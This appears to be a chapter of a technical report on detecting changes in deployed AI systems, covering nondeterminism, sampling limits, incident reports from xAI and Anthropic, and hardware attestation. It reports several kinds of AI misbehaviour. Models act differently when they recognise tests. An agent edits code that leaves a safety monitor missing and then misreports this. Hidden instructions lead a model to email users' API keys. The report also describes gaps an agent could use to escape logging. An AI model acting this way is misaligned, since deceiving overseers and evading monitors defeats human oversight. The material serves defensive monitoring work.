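Even with the right settings and no software faults, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

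At a temperature of zero, the server always chooses the most probable token. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then generates the rest of its answer from a different token.

The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process several requests together in a batch and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the calculation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason that services give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, as Willison notes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists other causes, including different GPU models, drivers and software libraries. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of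 GPUs and batch size. Always choosing the most likely token did not make the results reproducible, but using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

Exact comparison of outputs is unreliable for ordinary services. Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers at a temperature of zero, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

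Deterministic inference software keeps the order of operations the same whatever the batch size, so an operator can compare answers exactly. If the hardware and software are supposed to be the same, a single different token shows that something has changed, without repeated sampling. Deterministic software is slower, though. In one test summarised in an OpenAI forum thread on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that took 26 seconds with vLLM's default software took 42 seconds with the deterministic version.

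An exact match at zero temperature is weak evidence about the answers that users receive at higher temperatures. An update could raise the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 10% without making it the most likely answer. The test would give identical results, but users would see the harmful answer ten times as often.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose each run of a system fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An operator who sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

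After 300 runs without a failure, the operator can exclude only failure rates above one in 100. A service that handles a million requests a month could still fail nearly 10,000 times in that month. Excluding rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. An operator who saw no failures in 300 runs before an update and none in 300 runs after it could have missed an increase in the failure rate from one in 10,000 to almost one in 100.

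Comparing whole answers has the same problem. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in a Model Equality Testing sample of 250 answers.

Log probabilities can help only when a failure begins with a particular first token and the service returns that token's log probability. The operator can then read a probability of one in 10,000 from a single request, as a value of about −9.2. But the services that Chauvin and colleagues studied returned log probabilities for only the five to 20 most likely tokens, and the result would apply only to that prompt.

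If a fault appears only when a request contains a certain phrase, no number of runs without that phrase will reveal it.

### When the provider or the model recognises a test

Fixed prompts make it easy to repeat a comparison, but a dishonest provider can learn to recognise them. Cai, Shi and colleagues describe a provider that checks incoming requests against benchmark questions, sends any matches to the genuine model and answers everything else with a cheaper one. A provider could also send the letter "x" to the genuine model whenever it appears as a prompt.

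A model may also detect a test without the provider's help, because a fragment of Wikipedia or a published exam question doesn't look like a customer's request. If both the reference and the current model behave more carefully when they detect a test, their answers may match on the test prompts even though they differ in ordinary use.

Operators can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic requests, sending them from ordinary accounts and mixing them with normal traffic. New prompts are less likely to be recognised than repeated ones, but the operator needs the reference model's answers to them, and nobody can collect those after the supplier withdraws that model. An operator who expects this can collect a large set of answers while the reference model is still available, then use a different part of the set for each later test.

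## Incident reports of changed code around an AI model

Comparing a service's answers over time can show that it has changed, but rarely what changed. The company running the service can find out more easily, and it sometimes publishes an explanation after enough complaints. In four such explanations between May 2025 and April 2026, xAI and Anthropic traced all eight faults they described to prompts, settings or code around the model. A stock-trading firm had a similar failure in 2012, in a system with no AI model.

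### One server with the old code

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of the trading volume in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight's staff updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, later investigated what went wrong.

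According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no field) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time. One technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Power Peg used to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003. Two years later, its programmers moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router but did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led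 to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Its monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

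The loss occurred because new orders reached a server that still had the old code. The new code worked, so testing it would not have revealed the problem.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's review process.

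According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault, and xAI did not explain how it had at first missed the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI took more than a day to give a cause. It then promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes to them and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) described a similar episode from three months earlier.

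The next fault began when an update to code upstream of the Grok bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). As far as xAI's account goes, no one bypassed a review. The update restored a set of outdated instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without provocation. xAI's staff saw the replies the next morning, and the company disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. To find which instructions were responsible, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and observing the effect.

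The public copy of the prompt did not help find the fault. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand. That history showed a different change, which Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Either change, or both together, could have contributed to the antisemitic posts. xAI named the lines it held responsible but did not give results that would let outsiders separate the effects of the two changes.

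### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults that were harder to recognise than Grok's obviously wrong replies, because most answers from Anthropic's Claude models remained normal. Users began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. It found three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

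The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing code sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed sent more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people received a series of poor answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach every cloud platform until 18 September.

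On 25 August, Anthropic applied a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

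The remaining fault arose from a repair that Anthropic released in late August 2025. To choose a token, a server first narrows the possibilities to the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The August repair corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround.

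Removing the workaround also exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the server drops the first, it will choose the second 75% of the time, even though the model calculated all three probabilities correctly. Log probabilities taken before this step would have looked normal.

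This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code for that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the bug. It also withdrew the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

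Anthropic normally checks its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group, but these missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's frequent recovery from isolated mistakes, which keeps them from affecting the final score. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making the faults harder to reproduce.

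The routing fault would have been difficult to detect in any average. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request failed. The test by Gao and colleagues would be even less sensitive, because its expected statistic would be only 0.0064% (0.8% squared) of its full value.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, and this time the cause was in the harness, the code around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' programs call the models directly, so an operator who monitored only the API would have found no difference, however sensitive the test.

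On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and a message in the program explained the decision to users. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. The change involved no bug, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Still, an evaluation of Claude Code at its February default would not have described what most people were using in March.

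On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

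This change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests (tests of small pieces of code), end-to-end tests of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It later gave its models the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

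On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

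Detecting a loss this small takes a large test. Suppose a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. If the operator gives each version a separate random set of tasks and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, they need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Giving both versions the same tasks would usually reduce that number, because differences in difficulty would then affect both scores equally.

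Staff had also been using different builds of Claude Code from the public, as InfoQ (2026) notes, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers received. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. Some of the best evidence came from a user outside the company, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun editing sooner instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms.

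### Which checks would have caught each fault

According to the companies' accounts, none of the eight faults at xAI and Anthropic involved new weights, so an operator who had recorded only the model's name and a fingerprint of its weights would have seen no change. In Irregular's test, by contrast, an agent retrained its own model.

A health check would have missed all eight, as well as Knight's fault, because the systems kept running and responding, though Knight's server responded far too much.

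Comparing hashes would have caught some of these incidents. A hash is a short value computed from a file or a piece of memory, and it changes if the content changes. An operator can compare the hash of the running code with that of the approved release to check whether the right version is in place, or with that of the verified baseline to check whether anything has changed since the evaluation. The table covers the comparison with the approved release. No company reported running these checks, so the last two columns are inferences from the published accounts.

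| Fault | Time in service | Would the hash have differed from the approved release? | Behavioural test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's missed server | 45 minutes of trading | Yes, on one of eight servers | A flagged order sent to every server |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | Yes, if it covered the live prompt | Ordinary questions |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Only if it covered all the text sent to the model | Replies to extremist posts |
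| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first correction | Probably not | Many requests sent by the same route as users' requests |
| Claude's stray characters | 8 days | Probably not | A search for characters that do not belong |
| Claude's dropped tokens | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | No | Repeated prompts at realistic batch sizes |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 34 days | No | Anthropic's existing tests, which showed a slight loss |
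| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | No | A long session resumed after an hour's break |
| Claude Code's word limits | 4 days | No | A broad set of coding tasks |

Hashes are best suited to a fault like Knight's. Comparing the code on all eight servers would have exposed the one that didn't match, and staff could have done this before the market opened without knowing anything about Power Peg. A hash of Grok's live prompt could also have revealed the unauthorised edit of May 2025, as long as the person who made it could not also change the approved hash.

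It is less certain that a hash check would have caught the July fault. If xAI had hashed only the published prompt file, the hash could have matched while another part of the code added the old instructions. To catch the fault, xAI would have had to compare the complete text that reached the model with a version somebody had approved in advance.

In most of Anthropic's cases, the company had installed the code or prompt it intended to, so a matching hash would have been falsely reassuring. Comparing the code with the verified baseline would have flagged the releases as new, but also every harmless release. The comparison could still have shortened the search for a cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change in traffic distribution it had made that day. A dated list of changes would have given its engineers a few possible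 causes to check.

Behavioural tests could have caught all nine faults, but the right test is much easier to identify once the fault is known. Anthropic designed the change of 26 March for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so resuming one was an obvious test. But the change was meant to delete the old reasoning once, and the bug appeared only in later turns. An operator is more likely to catch such bugs by testing with stored state from real use and routing tests the same way as customers' requests. For this reason, Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

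A program can enforce an exact rule without anyone guessing what might go wrong. Knight's router should never have bought or sold more shares than customers had ordered. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router soon after the first excess order, whatever the cause. No equally simple rule can determine whether a coding agent has become more forgetful.

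### Selected cases and self-reported causes

Companies seldom publish incident reports about faults they caught before release. Most of the faults here were found through users, but this doesn't mean that internal tests usually fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many faults those tests stopped. Reports also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Grok's offensive replies lasted hours, while some of Claude's subtler faults lasted weeks, so even subtler ones have probably gone unreported. The code around the model was to blame for all eight faults, but this doesn't show how often that happens, because a search for incidents involving changed code will not find those caused by new weights.

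The accounts also differ in who established the cause. The SEC, a regulator, investigated Knight, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. xAI and Anthropic investigated their own incidents. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but its customers cannot inspect the servers to check this.

Even a company trying to be accurate can declare a problem over too soon. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) reported no ongoing issues, but according to the company's later account, the last installations of the routing fix took place on 16 and 18 September.

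AI systems can also be wrong about changes they have made themselves, so a system's own report is weak evidence of its condition. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that a coding change by one of its agents had left a safety monitor missing, and that the agent had reported otherwise.

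## Hashes and remote attestation of the running system

An operator who cannot rely on what a system reports about itself needs evidence that the system's software could not have forged. Remote attestation can provide this for the files a machine loads. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next, and a protected chip combines the hashes into a running value. The chip signs this value so that someone on another machine can check it.

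### Measuring a system as it loads

The chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate part or firmware inside the processor. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the TPM's 24 registers and its private keys, which should never leave the TPM. One key shows that the TPM is genuine, and another, the attestation key, signs reports.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record what has loaded. It can only extend a register, which replaces the old value r with

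r′ = H(r, m),

where m is the hash of the component about to load and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

Suppose a server loads the operating system's kernel, the inference server and the model's weights. The firmware hashes the kernel before starting it, the kernel hashes the inference server, and the inference server hashes the weights. Because each component is hashed before it runs, a malicious kernel can report false hashes for whatever loads after it but cannot remove its own hash from the register. SUSE, a Linux supplier, calls the first link in this chain the core root of trust for measurement. Nothing earlier can check that link, so its manufacturer has to vouch for it.

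A toy version of H shows why order and omission matter. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new hash and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0, and the hashes are 214 for the kernel, 587 for the inference server and 903 for the weights.

| What the machine measures | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| Kernel, inference server, weights | 214, 085, **498** |
| Kernel, weights, inference server | 214, 401, **394** |
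| Kernel, weights | 214, **401** |

A plain sum of the three hashes would be 1,704 in any order, so it would not reveal the change of order in the second row.

The toy function is easy to defeat. If an attacker ran an altered inference server with the hash 600, the register would hold 098 after that step, and a fake measurement of 812 would bring it to 498. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

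The machine reports its state by asking the TPM for a quote, a signed copy of the chosen registers, and sending it to the checker with a log of the individual hashes. The checker recalculates the register values from the log and compares them with the signed copy. If they match, the checker can look up each hash in a list of expected values to find any components that differ.

*TPM-Attest* (2026) tried this on a desktop computer as a way to detect cheating in Linux games. In 100 sessions for each type of tampering, the server rejected every log with missing or duplicated entries and every substituted program. These results follow from the arithmetic, so repeating the sessions adds little. None of the five types of tampering tested changed a program after it had loaded.

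A register's value depends on its whole history, including any hot swaps. Suppose the inference server in the toy example swaps in new weights with the hash 120 and later restores the old ones, extending the register each time. The register moves from 498 to 606 and then to 145. The server is running its original weights again, but the register will not return to 498 until the machine restarts, so the checker has to read the log to find out which weights are current.

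### Who checks the report, and how recent it is

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for attestation called RATS. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define several roles. For a hospital deciding whether to send patients' records to an AI service, the roles could be as follows:

- The attester is the AI service's machine, which produces the evidence.
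- The endorser, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches for the chip and its key.
- The reference value provider supplies the hashes to expect. For a verified baseline, this could be the organisation that evaluated it.
- The verifier compares the evidence with those hashes and issues a result.
- The relying party is the hospital, which decides what to do with the result.

The AI company may both run the verifier and supply the reference values, in which case the hospital learns only that the company's machines match the company's own list. If an independent evaluator published the hashes of the version it tested, the hospital could match the running system to that evaluation.

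The relying party can also make access depend on the result. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed. This can keep a model off an altered device, but if somebody alters the device after it passes, the model may still be on it.

A quote would be useless if a machine could resend an old one. To prevent this, the verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, which the TPM includes in the signed quote. The verifier rejects any quote with the wrong nonce. Alternatively, the quote can include a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that the verifier trusts, or an identifier that a separate service changes at regular intervals.

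A nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the hashes may be much older. A server that started in March may answer a nonce in October with a quote that still contains the hashes from March. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A relying party has to decide how much delay it will accept.

### Changes between the check and the use

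Code can change between the time it is checked and the time it is used, which security researchers call the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes an attacker who records a correct copy of the code, runs something else, and returns the recorded copy when a check arrives. The review recommends nonces as the usual defence. Nonces stop an attacker from resending an old answer, but not from changing the code in memory and restoring it before the next check. The machine's answer to the new nonce is then correct, even though the machine ran altered code between checks.

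*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) gives a stricter definition of security that covers this case. The verifier chooses a starting time, t₀. A scheme is secure if an attacker who changes the program memory after t₀ has almost no chance of producing the expected answer, even after undoing the change. The paper's design for microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) records when the program memory last changed. A server running a large model has much more memory, and much of it changes constantly in normal operation.

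This gap can matter in an AI system even without an attacker. Suppose an engineer loads experimental weights into a running server at 10:05 and restores the original weights at 10:50. If the update function does not extend the register, checks at 10:00 and 11:00 will both match, although users spent 45 minutes with a model that nobody had approved. The operator could prevent this by having the update function hash the new weights and extend the register before installing them. This would work only if the update function were part of the measured software and nothing else could write to the model's memory.

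Load-time measurement also doesn't cover the stored state of a running program. ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* explains that a program's security depends partly on its data structures and on which part of memory the processor is executing. In the earlier example of an agent that spends $179.20 under a $100 limit, the fault was in the stored state. Both versions of the harness could have matched their expected hashes while the converted total was wrong.

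### Linux file measurements and Keylime

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can extend measurement beyond startup by hashing files as programs use them. The open-source project Keylime collects these measurements from many machines. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Keylime's verifier sends each machine a nonce and a list of registers, and the machine returns a signed quote with its startup log and IMA log. In the example deployment in Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the verifier repeats this exchange periodically.

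In tests reported in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime took less than a second to detect a file that broke the rules, and about three seconds to cut the server off from the others by revoking its network key. An operator would also have to wait for the next periodic check.

The coverage depends on the IMA policy, which lists the files to measure. The policy in the 2019 tests covered every file that a machine executed or that the administrator account read. For many agents, this policy could miss an edit to the harness. When Linux runs a harness written in Python, it executes the Python interpreter and reads the harness's source files as data. If the agent runs under an ordinary account, as it should for safety, the policy would record the interpreter but could miss the source files. An operator would need to add rules covering the source files,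 weights, prompts and skill files that the agent's account reads.

The log omits some files because of where they are stored. The example policy in Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* excludes several types of file system, including temporary ones that keep files in memory. An agent could write a new tool there and run it without being logged. Nicholas Wang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, raised a related concern with Linux developers after experimenting with Keylime. Because IMA's policy can exclude whole file systems and Keylime's can ignore whole directories, the log may not show everything a machine has run.

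Sasaki and colleagues describe experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made Keylime's checks fail, even though nobody had attacked the machines. A security patch changes a file's hash just as malicious software does, so the check fails unless somebody has already added the new hash to the list of approved hashes. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. Sasaki and colleagues write that automatically generated policies reduce these problems but still require continuous monitoring.

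These false alarms are correct reports of changed files, and an operator who wants to preserve a verified baseline needs to know about the changes. But if 200 servers each install one unlisted update a month, staff will receive 2,400 alarms a year and may start to ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored its 97 emails. To avoid this, the operator can approve each update and add its hash to the list before installing it.

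Sasaki and colleagues address another gap, left when only part of a system is protected. A trusted execution environment is an area of memory that the processor isolates even from the operating system. Attestation can show that the code inside it is genuine, but a malicious program outside can still call that code, change its inputs or alter its results. An AI system would have the same weakness if attestation covered the model server but not the harness.

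One design uses a separate program to hash the calling program when the operator installs it and whenever it calls the protected code. This shortens the time between check and use, but assumes that no attacker can change the Linux kernel or the hashing program after startup. Protected environments also have gaps. *PDRIMA* (2025), which proposes a way to measure code while it runs inside ARM processors' protected environment, found only one existing tool in use for this purpose, and attackers could bypass that tool.

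### Measuring an agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that extends attestation to models and agents. Omega runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud company cannot read or change it. The model runs on an Nvidia H100 GPU with similar protection.

Measuring every component for each request would take about 26 seconds, so Omega keeps the measurements of the parts that it expects to stay the same:

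| What Omega measures | When | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Platform, including the GPU | When the user first connects | 8.3 s |
| Model | On an application's first use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | On an application's first use | 1.6 s |
| User's input and the result | For every request | About 0.2 s |

With each result, the user receives a signed report that combines the new measurements with the stored ones. It identifies the model, any adapters, the agent's code and the rules in force. If the operator changed an adapter, only the hash for that part would change. A single hash of the whole system would show only that something had changed.

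Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that whenever a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system in the stated configuration has computed the result. The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol and assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. They ran their experiments without a measured startup, on a prototype that did not yet isolate its components at different privilege levels. The timings are useful evidence of overhead, but the experiments don't show how well the finished system would resist an attacker.

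Reusing the model's measurement saves 15.6 seconds per request but lengthens the gap between check and use. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component stays unchanged once Omega has validated it, and they don't try to protect against later compromise. If a flaw in the model server let someone change the weights in memory, the next report could still include the old hash.

Omega also encrypts an agent's long-term memory and numbers each entry, so it can detect an altered entry or an old copy that the cloud company has restored. These checks do not test whether an entry is good advice, so SE-Agent's memory could have passed them while reducing the agent's refusals.

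Another experiment with Omega shows that a model's identity guarantees little about its behaviour. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b malicious instructions hidden in its context, such as an order to email the user's API keys (passwords that programs use for online services) to a stranger. The model made the harmful tool calls in about 98% of attempts. With Omega's rules on which tools and arguments an agent may use, none of the attacks succeeded, though stopping one of the five types depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The model's hash would have been the same with and without the rules.

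### Comparing the model, tools and prompt before a run

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses a faster check that needs no special hardware. Before an agent answers a request from another organisation, ATI checks that the agent's model, a selected tool and the hash of its system prompt match the values recorded when the agent was set up. If any of them differs, ATI refuses the request before the model runs.

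The tests of the system used simulated organisations, with five models, five wordings of each attack and three attempts at each combination. A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped each attack. Four of the judges were also among the models tested, so a model could be grading its own work.

| Change to the agent | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---:|---:|
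| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, attacks failed only when the model refused to carry them out. The first row is the most informative because the replacement model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the work normally, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the change.

ATI checks less than these figures suggest. It identifies a tool by its module and function names, so it would accept edited code inside the function if those names stayed the same. Two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are available only through services, so ATI could not have hashed their weights. It would not detect a supplier changing the weights behind an approved name.

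Nguyen and Husain acknowledge further limits. In the tests, the check ran in the same process as the agent and relied on what the host computer reported, so an attacker who controlled the host could falsify it. It did not measure the program's compiled code, its container or the host itself. It ran only once, when a request first arrived. If the agent passed the work to another agent, ATI did not check the second agent's configuration.

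The configuration check did not help the system stop hidden instructions in the data that an agent read, because such instructions leave the model, the tool and the system prompt unchanged. The system stopped them 52% of the time both with and without the check.

ATI can still prevent many accidental changes with almost no overhead. Comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to hash the prompt.

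### Tying an action to the machine that took it

ATI also keeps a signed log of the agent's actions. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. But deleting entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A TPM register can reveal this because it holds the value that the full chain should produce. The register has to be on a machine that the attacker cannot restart unnoticed, since a restart resets it.

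Even a complete log with valid signatures does not prove what produced the actions it records. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature shows only that somebody used the agent's key. If an operator swapped the model or turned off a safety filter, the same software could keep writing correctly signed entries that named the approved version.

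Sokolov's solution is to sign the action and the machine's state together. The machine hashes an action's recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, and the TPM includes this hash in a signed quote of its registers, one of which contains the model's hash. A reviewer can then check whether the outcome, the model and the time belong together.

He tried four cases. The checking program accepted a quote from the approved state and flagged one in which the model's hash had changed. It rejected an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce and a false outcome attached to a genuine quote. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM and an arbitrary number in place of a real model's hash. It shows that the steps work together but gives no evidence about security on real hardware.

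The TPM signs whatever outcome the software gives it, so the measured software must pass on the model's real answer for the quote to be good evidence that the model produced the outcome. Sokolov adds that a reviewer usually cannot confirm an answer by rerunning the model, because the model may choose its words at random and the same weights can give slightly different results.

### What a match establishes

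If the hashes match those of the verified baseline, the measured files are almost certainly identical to the ones evaluated. A match is stronger evidence than any comparison of the system's answers, because it can rule out a backdoor added to the weights file after the evaluation, even one that responds only to a single rare phrase. It can't rule out a backdoor that was already there, and it covers only the parts that the machine measured, at the moment it measured them.

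| Part of the system | What a hash can identify | What can change despite a match |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the operator's machine | The file that the server loaded | The copy in memory |
| Harness | The source files that the policy covers | Code the harness loads later, and its stored data |
| System prompt | The text as hashed | Text that users, tools and documents add |
| Agent's memory | Its contents at one moment | Everything the agent writes afterwards |
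| Rented model or remote tool | Only its name or address, unless the supplier provides attestation | Anything on the supplier's machines |

Memory is hard to compare with a baseline because it changes legitimately in every session. An operator can restore a copy of the original memory for a test, but the live agent's memory will soon have a different hash.

Each supplier of a remote part would have to provide its own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for large network routers, in which each module produces evidence about itself and a main module collects it all for the verifier. An agent's operator could likewise collect reports from its model and tool suppliers. Until the suppliers provide them, the operator has to rely on comparing the remote parts' answers with stored ones.

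A system that matches its verified baseline can still behave badly if the evaluation missed faults in that baseline. A mismatch may come from a change as minor as a corrected spelling mistake in a comment, so the operator has to examine the change and test the new version.

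## What an integrity record should contain

When a running system no longer matches its verified baseline, the operator needs to know what changed, who changed it and whether anyone tested the result. An integrity record, a tamper-evident history of every change since the baseline, can supply this information. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes recording software for AI agents, gives examples of questions that are hard to answer without good records. An engineer might ask which version of a prompt caused a fault, and an auditor might ask "which model processed this person's data on 15 March".

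### A test for inclusion

The record should include any change that can alter the system's outputs, its permissions, or the means of measuring either, even if the change has no known effect, because nobody knows the full effect of a change in advance. A record limited to changes with known effects would have left out Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code, which looked harmless until later tests.

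The test needs to cover permissions separately because a change to them may not show in the outputs. An agent that gains write access to a payments system may give the same answers for months before using that access. Changes to measurement belong in the record because they can hide a change in behaviour or look like one, as happened with Zara's stricter reviewer.

Ordinary requests fall outside the test because they affect only the current answer, unless the system saves something from them for later requests to use. Correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment usually falls outside it too, but not if the agent reads its own source code before editing it. It is simpler to record every change to the files the harness or model reads and mark the trivial ones as cosmetic.

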